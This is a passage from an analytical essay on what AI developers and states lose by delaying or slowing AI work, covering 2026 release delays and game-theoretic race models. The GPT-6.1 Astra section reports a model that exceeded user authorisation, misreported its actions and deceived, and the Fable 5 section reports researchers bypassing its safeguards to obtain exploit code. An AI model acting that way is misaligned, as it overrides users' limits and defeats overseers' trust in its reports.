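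That is one comeback in one market, and OpenAI kept its lead among consumers. Gan's prize goes to whoever leads commercially after AI has surpassed human scientists, so the 2026 ranking is only an interim result. The same comeback cannot also count as evidence for a high ρ.

All these figures come from a period in which people still directed most AI work. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, finds that businesses' use of AI rises and falls with the working week, as their other card spending does, and that weekend use is not growing. The commercial market doesn't yet look like one in which AI systems work around the clock unsupervised, though payments by Ramp's customers don't show how AI developers use models inside their own laboratories.

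If AI took over most AI research, a delay of the same number of weeks could reduce a follower's profit much more. Under Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula, with the illustrative rates used earlier, a follower seven weeks behind earns 85% of the leader's profit, and one four months behind earns 67%. If research went ten times as fast, seven weeks would bring as much progress as 16 months do today. The follower would then earn 20% of the leader's profit, or 2% if it were four months behind. Followers might also use AI to catch up faster, which would shorten the gap in weeks and offset some of the loss.

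Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about every serious threat, so this claim may be gloomier than what Anthropic's managers privately expect. But a company that believed it would have little confidence that its current market share could protect it if it arrived late.

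## Cases in which an AI developer released late or held a model back

The market figures above compare companies that differ in many ways besides their launch dates. A more direct test is to look at developers that had a model ready, or nearly ready, and waited. Several have done so, mostly in 2026, and some of their executives have said what they think their companies lost by waiting.

How a delay affects a developer depends partly on whether it postpones release or training. A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales immediately but can still use the model in its own research. If it postpones training instead, customers notice nothing at first, but its later models may all arrive late.

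### Claude and Google's chatbot

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published the month Claude came out, Anthropic wrote that it had decided to use the model for safety research instead of offering it to the public because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also said it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating those capabilities. It began to offer Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed.

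Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, nearly a year after training it but less than four months after ChatGPT came out. Not all of the delay after training was deliberate, because a newly trained model still needs testing, servers and a product built around it.

In a podcast interview that the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported in February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had worried that releasing Claude would start an arms race. He called the decision to hold it back "very commercially expensive" and said the company "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". He thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months.

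By December 2025, ChatGPT's mobile app had more than 150 times as many daily users as Claude's. But Anthropic was a very young company in 2022. Even if it had released Claude then, it might not have had the money or computing power to serve an audience of ChatGPT's size, or it might have released Claude mainly as a tool for businesses. Amodei is well placed to judge, but the claim of a costly sacrifice also supports his company's reputation for caution.

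Google demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but opened its public chatbot, Bard (later renamed Gemini), only in March 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, Google executives told staff that a chatbot's mistakes could harm Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

Claude and Bard reached the public in the same month, after ChatGPT. Less than three years later, Gemini's app had about 25 times as many daily users as Claude's, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI among businesses that use Ramp and listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Launch timing can't explain such different results. Google could promote its chatbot through its search engine and Android phones, and Anthropic had models that programmers liked.

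### Claude Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, which was probably the best model in the world at the time. It kept the model from general release for about four months, from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is highly critical of the company. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it described the model as too dangerous for the public and restricted access out of concern that people could use it to find and exploit software flaws. An unauthorised group still gained access on the day of the announcement.

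On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards intended to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners for defensive work.

Tech Trenches quotes an October post on X in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Competitors had gained ground but apparently hadn't caught up. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), written at the end of June, still counted OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 among the less capable models. If that is right, Anthropic kept first place and mainly lost months in which it could have sold the best model. Few developers could wait so long and stay ahead, because the median time at the top of Epoch AI's capability ranking was about seven weeks.

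Anthropic's revenue does not show the loss from Fable 5 being unavailable. Revenue grew much faster in the second quarter of 2026, when the public could use the model for only about three days, than in the third, when it was on sale almost throughout. This difference is not good evidence that a company sells more by withholding its best model.

More likely, demand was rising so fast that it hid the effect of the delay. Anthropic also had other strong models to sell, including Claude Opus 4.7 in May and Opus 4.8 by June. Some customers who would have bought Mythos probably bought Opus instead, so Anthropic lost only the difference between what they would have spent and what they did spend. A developer with a single product would lose much more. We also can't tell how much of the four-month delay came from caution alone. A company that is short of computing power may delay a large model because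 it can't yet serve it to everyone, in which case the safety work adds little delay.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

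The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce. Anthropic said the bypass exposed no unusual abilities, because several older models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

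Fable 5 also came back slightly different. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected more harmless coding requests. Subscribers could use Fable 5 within their plans only until 7 July, for up to half of their weekly limits. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* notes that Anthropic had originally offered a longer period. The government's conditions included that it evaluate Anthropic's models and promptly receive reports of vulnerabilities. Any change in sales after 1 July therefore reflects these differences as well as the weeks when the model was unavailable.

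Even so, this is the best of the 2026 cases for measuring what an interruption costs, because the order came suddenly and the government did not time it to suit Anthropic's sales or engineering. The simplest comparison would use Anthropic's individual customer records to match customers who started using Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with similar customers who did not, then follow both groups' spending on Claude and on rival models for several months. Both groups would face the same growth in demand and the same competitor launches, so a relative fall in the early users' spending on Claude would suggest that the suspension had driven them away.

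However, people who try a new model within three days probably spend more on AI than others, and their spending may grow faster. Correcting for this would also require data on how early users of a previous model, such as Opus 4.8, behaved in the weeks after its launch. The comparison would still leave out customers who had no chance to try Fable 5 in June and chose a competitor's model instead.

Public figures allow only a loose upper limit on the immediate loss. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was at most about $19 billion, or $207 million a day. If all its sales had stopped for the 19 days before access returned, it would have lost at most about $3.9 billion. The real loss must have been much smaller, because customers could still buy every other Claude model. After the relaunch, requests that the new safeguards blocked went automatically to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic clearly regarded that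 model as a usable substitute for at least some work.

This limit also shows why sales during a delay are a poor measure of its full cost. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and $3.9 billion is about 0.4% of that. Gan's baseline cost of 2.75% a month would imply a loss of about 1.7% over 19 days, or more than $16 billion. Gan's figure is uncertain and describes late arrival in a race to develop AI, whereas Anthropic only had to take a product off the market. If a delay did cost that much, at least three quarters of the loss would come from weaker sales in later years and would not appear in the accounts for June.

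### GPT-6.1 Astra and the delays at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to handle longer tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra and gave no new date.

Jain, the head of safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had improved in some respects, such as being less likely to avoid work. But it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, and it did not always report its actions accurately. These details come from Reuters, as relayed by the Romanian news agency Mediafax in *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. The model also behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. Moon (2026) cites a similar *New York Times* account in *OpenAI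 reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

A business that leaves an AI system to work alone needs it to follow instructions and report its actions honestly, so the faults that made GPT-6.1 Astra less safe also made it a worse product. OpenAI might have lost customers by releasing it. An estimate of what the cancellation cost should therefore compare OpenAI's actual sales with those of a company selling a faulty model, rather than one that worked as planned, because OpenAI did not have a working model to sell.

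OpenAI also had other models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Ramp's count of paying firms would hardly change if customers just delayed spending more.

OpenAI also paused some of its training during 2026. Existing products stay on sale during a training pause, so the damage would appear only when later models arrived behind their rivals, perhaps months afterwards. A staged release may do damage sooner, because customers who have to wait may delay their spending or try a competitor, but the developer can continue its research and may reach the next level of capability on time.

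Meta delayed its Muse model in the same year. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it could release a model late without losing much revenue, even if the delay hurt its position in AI. Its case is therefore weak evidence of what a company such as Anthropic would lose. The delay might have hurt Meta more if it had been leading, because it would have had a lead to lose.

### Anthropic's slower autumn

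At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one model.

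Anthropic's competitors did not all wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and reactions to the announcement. Google claimed that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, came first in a ranking of coding agents. Coding matters a lot to Anthropic's revenue, so Anthropic could lose money if programmers came to prefer another model. But it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and postponing a training run would not affect sales of either.

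The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the delay. Only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start, and it will decide when its security is good enough. But the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

A six-week delay may also cause a developer to lose more progress than it once did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent more than two months inside Anthropic and reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the central estimate, Anthropic gave up as much progress in six weeks as it would previously have made in twelve. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers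 are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's share price rose by 7% or 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. The rise is not firm evidence of how investors viewed the six-week delay, though Tech Trenches concludes from it that they did not see the delay as harmful. The prospectus had disclosed the delay a month earlier. MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. In the same announcement, Amodei called for a law that would slow every leading developer, which might protect Anthropic's position.

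The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before and then recovered to almost $99. At Gan's baseline rate, a six-week delay would reduce Anthropic's expected payoff by about 3.8%, and an effect of that size would be hard to detect among such large movements.

Because OpenAI had also shelved a model that autumn, comparing the two companies would understate what either would lose by slowing down alone. In a race between three evenly matched labs under Gan's baseline assumptions, a lab that alone arrives a month late loses about 2.5% of its expected payoff because it is less likely to win. If one of its two rivals is also a month late, it loses only about 1.3%. An observer who compared only the two late labs would see no change in their relative position and might think the delay had done no harm.

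Google's releases could allow a better comparison if Google held nothing back for similar reasons. One could check whether customers who regularly used several companies' models moved more of their spending to Gemini after mid-October than they had after earlier Gemini launches. The difference would still reflect both the delays at Anthropic and OpenAI and any improvement in Gemini.

### The price of slowing alone and together

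In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated slowdown would give leading developers more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This implies that a developer slowing down alone might well sacrifice some advantage. He also warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

In September, Anthropic unilaterally promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which need not delay a model by much. Amodei left limits on the pace of progress to agreements between companies, some of which would need government support for legal reasons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared.

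By November, Anthropic had started to accept some delay on its own. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, although safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days from every leading developer. The difference fits the race models' prediction that a lab will accept a much longer delay if its rivals have to wait too. It can't be used to calculate how much a lab loses from each day of delay, though, because Amodei describes the shorter period as an experiment and says Anthropic may extend it.

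Anthropic warned investors more directly, saying in the risk section of its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and could reduce revenue. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He did not give a dollar figure for these losses in that passage.

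Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts only part of the claim. He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice because of outside pressure. The Fable 5 suspension was plainly a case of outside pressure, so its cost should not count as a sacrifice for safety.

A slower race can also suit the company that proposes it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. If every developer slows down equally, the leader is more likely to keep its lead, while a follower may lose a chance to catch up. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests another commercial motive, which is that spending billions racing to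 build the most capable models may not be the best way to sell them. These motives make a company's willingness to slow down weak evidence of how much it expects to lose, though its safety reasons may still be true.

Caution may also offset some of the lost revenue. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice once recruits told them this. He thinks customers sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly to fit in. If the benefit is real, a delay that loses Anthropic sales could also help it hire better researchers, which would make up for part of the loss.

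Amodei adds that a company can influence its competitors in this way without being the leader, although it has less influence when it is behind. For a developer that cares about how others build AI, this influence is part of the second-place payoff. It makes ρ higher than it would be if only profits counted, but only if the developer stays close enough to the frontier for its rivals to care what it does.

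## What a state loses by coming second

A company that falls behind may lose customers and staff, but it can still rely on courts and police for protection from its rivals. A state has no comparable protection. If a rival gets far more capable AI first, a state may find it harder to defend itself or refuse the rival's demands. Its second-place payoff therefore depends on its security as well as its income.

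### When two states would both hold back

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models two states trying to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. If the winner keeps control of its ASI, it gets 1 and the loser gets ρ, or 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. C can be above 1, because a state may think that extinction would be far worse than a rival's supremacy.

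Each state either races or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state takes full precautions and avoids this risk, but it gives up speed. The effect of that lost speed on its chance of winning depends on σ, which they call technological uncertainty. When σ is 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5. If the two states are equally capable, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%.

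Suppose the rival pauses. Racing adds 32 percentage points to the state's chance of winning, which is worth 0.32W. It also brings a 15% risk of catastrophe in the 82% of cases in which the state wins. Each catastrophe costs it 1 + C, the difference between a safe win and a disaster. The state therefore does at least as well by pausing if

0.82 × 0.15 × (1 + C) ≥ 0.32W,

which, without the rounding, gives C ≥ 2.59W − 1. If the rival races, pausing cuts the state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, and the same method gives C ≥ 9.86W − 1.

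| Winner's advantage W | Payoff ratio ρ | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 2.95 |

Below the first threshold both states race, and above the second both pause. Between the two thresholds, each state wants to do whatever its rival does, so the outcome depends on trust. A better second-place payoff reduces the trust required. If C is 2.5 and W is 1, a state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 61% chance that its rival will pause too. If W is 0.7, a 31% chance is enough.

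The table's ρ counts the value of survival in C, as Tan's ratio does. If catastrophe is instead valued at zero, the first prize is 1 + C and the second-place payoff is 1 − W + C. In every row, a state then matches a rival's pause if ρ is at least 0.61 and pauses alone if ρ is at least 0.90.

Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for W = 1 to 0.76 and 2.16. The parameter σ determines how much luck affects the result, so a higher σ works like a lower contest sensitivity, κ. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always builds ASI.

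They also call the pause a moratorium, although two pausing states still develop ASI and one of them still wins. A real moratorium would leave both without it. If one state then broke the agreement and was certain to win, it would expect a payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C. If each state valued a world without ASI at 0.5, it would be tempted to cheat unless C were at least 2.33, whatever the value of W. W would still matter to a state deciding whether to trust its rival, because it determines how badly off that state would be if the rival cheated and won.

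Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high. They cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and concern about risk does not show how a government weighs that risk against losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he believes W is close to 1.

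### When a state's own restraint makes no difference

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a simpler model from the research organisation RAND. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B, so ρ is B/A. Each country develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first, where x is below 50%. If either country accelerates, both pay an expected cost c. Mutual restraint is stable if

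(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

The left side is the extra chance of winning from accelerating alone, multiplied by the difference between the prizes. If A is 100 and x is 20%, c must exceed 30 when ρ is 0, 15 when ρ is 0.5, and 6 when ρ is 0.8.

This resembles the first threshold of Roussel and colleagues, but the models differ on how a state should respond to a rival that is already racing. In the RAND model, the cost c falls on both countries as soon as either accelerates. A country that holds back alone gives up some of its chance of winning and gets no extra safety, so it should accelerate if its rival does, however large c is. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the danger comes only from the winner. A careful state may therefore prevent a catastrophe by winning, so it pauses alone if C is high enough. This gives more support to unilateral caution, but it depends on the assumption that the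 loser's system can never do harm.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries earn income while they wait for AGI. Suppose A is 100, B is 0, x is 20% and c is 10, so accelerating alone offers a net gain of 20 when AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each period, restraint is stable if it earns at least 2.2 more per period than accelerating alone would. With a 50% chance, restraint must earn at least 20 more. Raising B to 50 reduces these amounts to about 0.6 and 5. The second-place payoff matters more to countries that think AGI is close, because they have less time to earn income before it arrives.

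In reality, the country that accelerates might well earn more in the meantime because it has better AI to use and sell. Something else would then have to sustain restraint. Abraham and colleagues find that each country can deter the other by threatening to accelerate permanently, if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and mutual restraint leaves each country better off per period than mutual acceleration. The threat works only if each can detect the other's acceleration.

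### Leaders and laggards

The thresholds above are for equally capable states. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader pauses regardless of what its rival does once C reaches 1.35. The laggard matches the leader's pause only if C is at least 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

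These results bear on US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced computer chips to China, partly to keep the US lead. At C = 2.5, two equal states could both pause and avoid the risk, or both race and face a 15% chance of catastrophe. With the larger gap, only the laggard races, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. The controls would reduce risk if both states would otherwise race, but they would make an agreement to pause harder to reach.

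Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study similar questions in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), using a model in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait for a chance to learn more. A state that fully masters the technology can deploy it without danger. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 after a disaster. Adding 1 to each payoff, so that disaster counts as zero, gives the payoffs used by Armstrong and colleagues, with ρ equal to 1 − e.

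A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits to deploy unless it catches up. In that case, a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. But if the laggard is very hostile and has a reasonable chance of winning, it deploys too early, and the danger falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues expect that Britain would not take such risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

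In the model, higher enmity either increases the risk of disaster or has no effect. The effect of safety research is less predictable. In one example, ρ is 0.7 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version has more than a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states wait at first and use only the weaker version if they draw level. If the chance is below about 17%, they deploy the most powerful version from the start. A modest safety improvement can therefore make a disaster more likely overall. These results describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so real states could do worse.

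### Whether a lead would be decisive

Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, and so do many people who want their country to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, lay out these advocates' argument before disputing it. The argument is that AGI could do most or all human work, including AI research, so each system would help to build a better one. The leading country would pull further ahead in science and production, then use that advantage to build weapons its rivals could not match. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a leading advocate of this view, writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

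The argument depends heavily on how fast research would go. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Critics reply that armies still have to buy, build and learn to use whatever AI systems design. A country could improve its software in weeks but would probably need much longer to build a fleet of ships.

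In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two conditions for a decisive military advantage. First, ASI must improve a country's military power very suddenly. If the improvement is gradual, rivals with their own projects can roughly keep up, or see the danger and try to stop the leader. Second, ASI must defeat nuclear deterrence. A country that could not win a conventional war may still be safe if its enemy believes it would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

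The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the second condition will hold. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against its missiles. An attacker would have to destroy almost every weapon on the first attempt, using a plan it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

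Fearon's argument implies a limit on how much a nuclear power could lose by coming second, but it doesn't apply to a country without nuclear weapons or a reliable ally that has them. W therefore depends partly on which country loses. An American victory might leave China independent but a smaller country unable to refuse American demands. Even a nuclear power could lose influence abroad, or lose disputes too small to be worth a nuclear war.

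Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner could dominate everyone else. They note that without a decisive advantage, losing is much less frightening, because the other countries could resist together and might catch up in time. Some analysts think espionage would quickly erase a lead. A follower that stole the leader's model could skip years of research, though it would still need enough computing power to run the model at scale.

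Much of the disagreement about W is about the probability of a decisive lead. Suppose the loser gets nothing if the lead is decisive and keeps 80% of the winner's payoff otherwise. Someone who gives a decisive lead a 30% chance should use a ρ of 0.56, while someone who gives it a 70% chance should use 0.24. For equal states in the model of Roussel and colleagues, the first person would match a rival's pause if C were at least 0.14 and the second if it were at least 0.97, so they could recommend different policies even if they agreed about the danger of ASI.

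Governments act on their beliefs about W, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger as a long period before AGI when each country is unsure what the other can do. She argues that a faster and more open race might be more stable because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself dangerous because developers in a hurry cut corners.

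### How the case for racing works against itself

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that ASI would be decisive and that governments know it. They argue that a sensible rival that saw the United States about to build ASI would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent and perhaps its independence, so it might attack data centres or chip factories first. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited.

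A country can avoid this danger only if its rivals do not realise what is at stake, do not know about the project, or think they can still win. The first contradicts the assumptions behind racing, and the second is unlikely for such a large project. The third requires a close race, which the country might lose.

The risk of war makes racing less attractive. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the value of C at which two equal states with W = 1 would each match the other's pause is 1.59. It falls to 0.55 if a state that wins by racing faces an extra 10% chance of a war as bad as losing control of ASI. A better second-place payoff would also reduce the risk of war directly, because a country that expects to live safely after losing has less reason to attack the likely winner.

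Katzke and Futerman add that a system able to overpower a superpower's army could also overpower the country that built it. They expect the danger of losing control to be greatest when capabilities grow extremely fast, which is also the scenario that would give the winner a decisive lead. If so, W and the danger rise together, and treating them as independent exaggerates the benefit of racing when W is high.

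Their last objection is that whoever controlled such a system would have enormous power at home as well as abroad, so an American victory could undermine the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect. This would seriously harm citizens, but it may not deter decision-makers if they expect to hold the power themselves. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that leaders have their own interests and election dates.

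Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the others would too. They think inspectors could provide that confidence, because an ASI project would look different from civilian AI work. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so closely connected that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. The disagreement may depend on what an agreement prohibits, because a few enormous training projects should be easier to find than thousands of military uses of ordinary AI.

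### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For the 49 months in between, only the United States had atomic weapons.

The American nuclear monopoly did not make the Soviet Union submit. Stalin kept control of eastern Europe and rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 with Soviet support. Later that year Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin, and the United States and its allies flew in supplies for almost a year until the blockade ended. The bomb may have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, but we cannot know whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

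Part of the reason was that the United States had few bombs, about nine in 1946 and 50 in 1948. It could have done terrible damage to Soviet cities, but it couldn't be sure of stopping the Soviet army from advancing across Europe. American leaders also chose not to start a preventive war, although some people urged them to do so while the monopoly lasted. A state with a lead can dominate its rivals only if it is able and willing to use that lead.

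The Soviet Union caught up through its own research and through spying. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project at Los Alamos, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed its design. Soviet scientists also knew from Hiroshima that such a weapon would work. They still had to obtain uranium and build reactors, which took years. The Central Intelligence Agency underestimated their progress, and weeks before the Soviet test it still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

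The United States did not turn its lead on the hydrogen bomb into control over the Soviet Union either. It tested a full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of a comparable two-stage design three years later. The Soviet Union came second twice and remained a superpower for decades, which suggests that its W was well below 1.

This is one pair of rivals, and AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could raise or lower W. AI may speed up AI research, whereas an atomic bomb did not help anyone design the next one. If AI made research ten times as fast, the leader could make 49 months of progress at today's pace in about five months. A country can also copy a trained model far more quickly than it can make plutonium. AI might therefore have no equivalent of the small arsenal that limited American power in the 1940s, except a shortage of chips and electricity.

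On the other hand, software is easier for a follower to steal than a factory. China already has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked during the American monopoly. If Fearon is right about deterrence, China would start out much safer in second place than the Soviet Union did.

The bomb project also shows how a race can continue after its original justification has gone. Stafford and colleagues recall that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the test. The United States accepted the risk partly because it feared a German bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test, but the project went ahead. By then the United States wanted the bomb for its war against Japan.

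### The gap between the United States and China

Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best models by about four months. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so this is a rough estimate of the gap between the United States and China. The true gap could be wider, because American companies sometimes hold back their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or narrower if Chinese companies do the same.

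A four-month gap matters little if military power comes from using AI widely. Katzke and Futerman note that a country might gain its advantage by spreading AGI through its economy, so the first developer would not necessarily dominate. If AI spread gradually, as industrial machinery did, other countries would probably have time to keep up. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models while China concentrates on deploying existing ones. A country that concentrates on deployment can benefit from a rival's discovery, so its second-place payoff, B, may be fairly high.

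Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If this is right, an American programme designed to win could lead China to start one, because in every version of the RAND model a country wants to accelerate once it believes that the other will.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Day After AGI, a series of wargames run by RAND. The organisers give participants a scenario that is both an immediate crisis for American security and a sign of where AI is heading. Someone playing the National Security Advisor then leads a discussion of what it means and how the government should respond. These games can reveal gaps in a government's plans, but they are a poor test of W, and so of whether a lead would bring dominance, because the organisers decide in the scenario what the AI can do.

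A country can also improve its second-place payoff without knowing who will win. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They present this as an alternative to trying to win the race or slow it down. Better defences would lower W both by leaving the United States safer if China came first and by giving China less to gain from coming first.

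Some defences would make second place safer for one state but more dangerous for its rival. A missile shield that could stop every Chinese warhead would make the United States much safer in second place, but it would also remove the deterrent that makes second place tolerable for China. Protecting power grids and military networks from cyberattack carries less of this risk because it does not threaten China's ability to retaliate.
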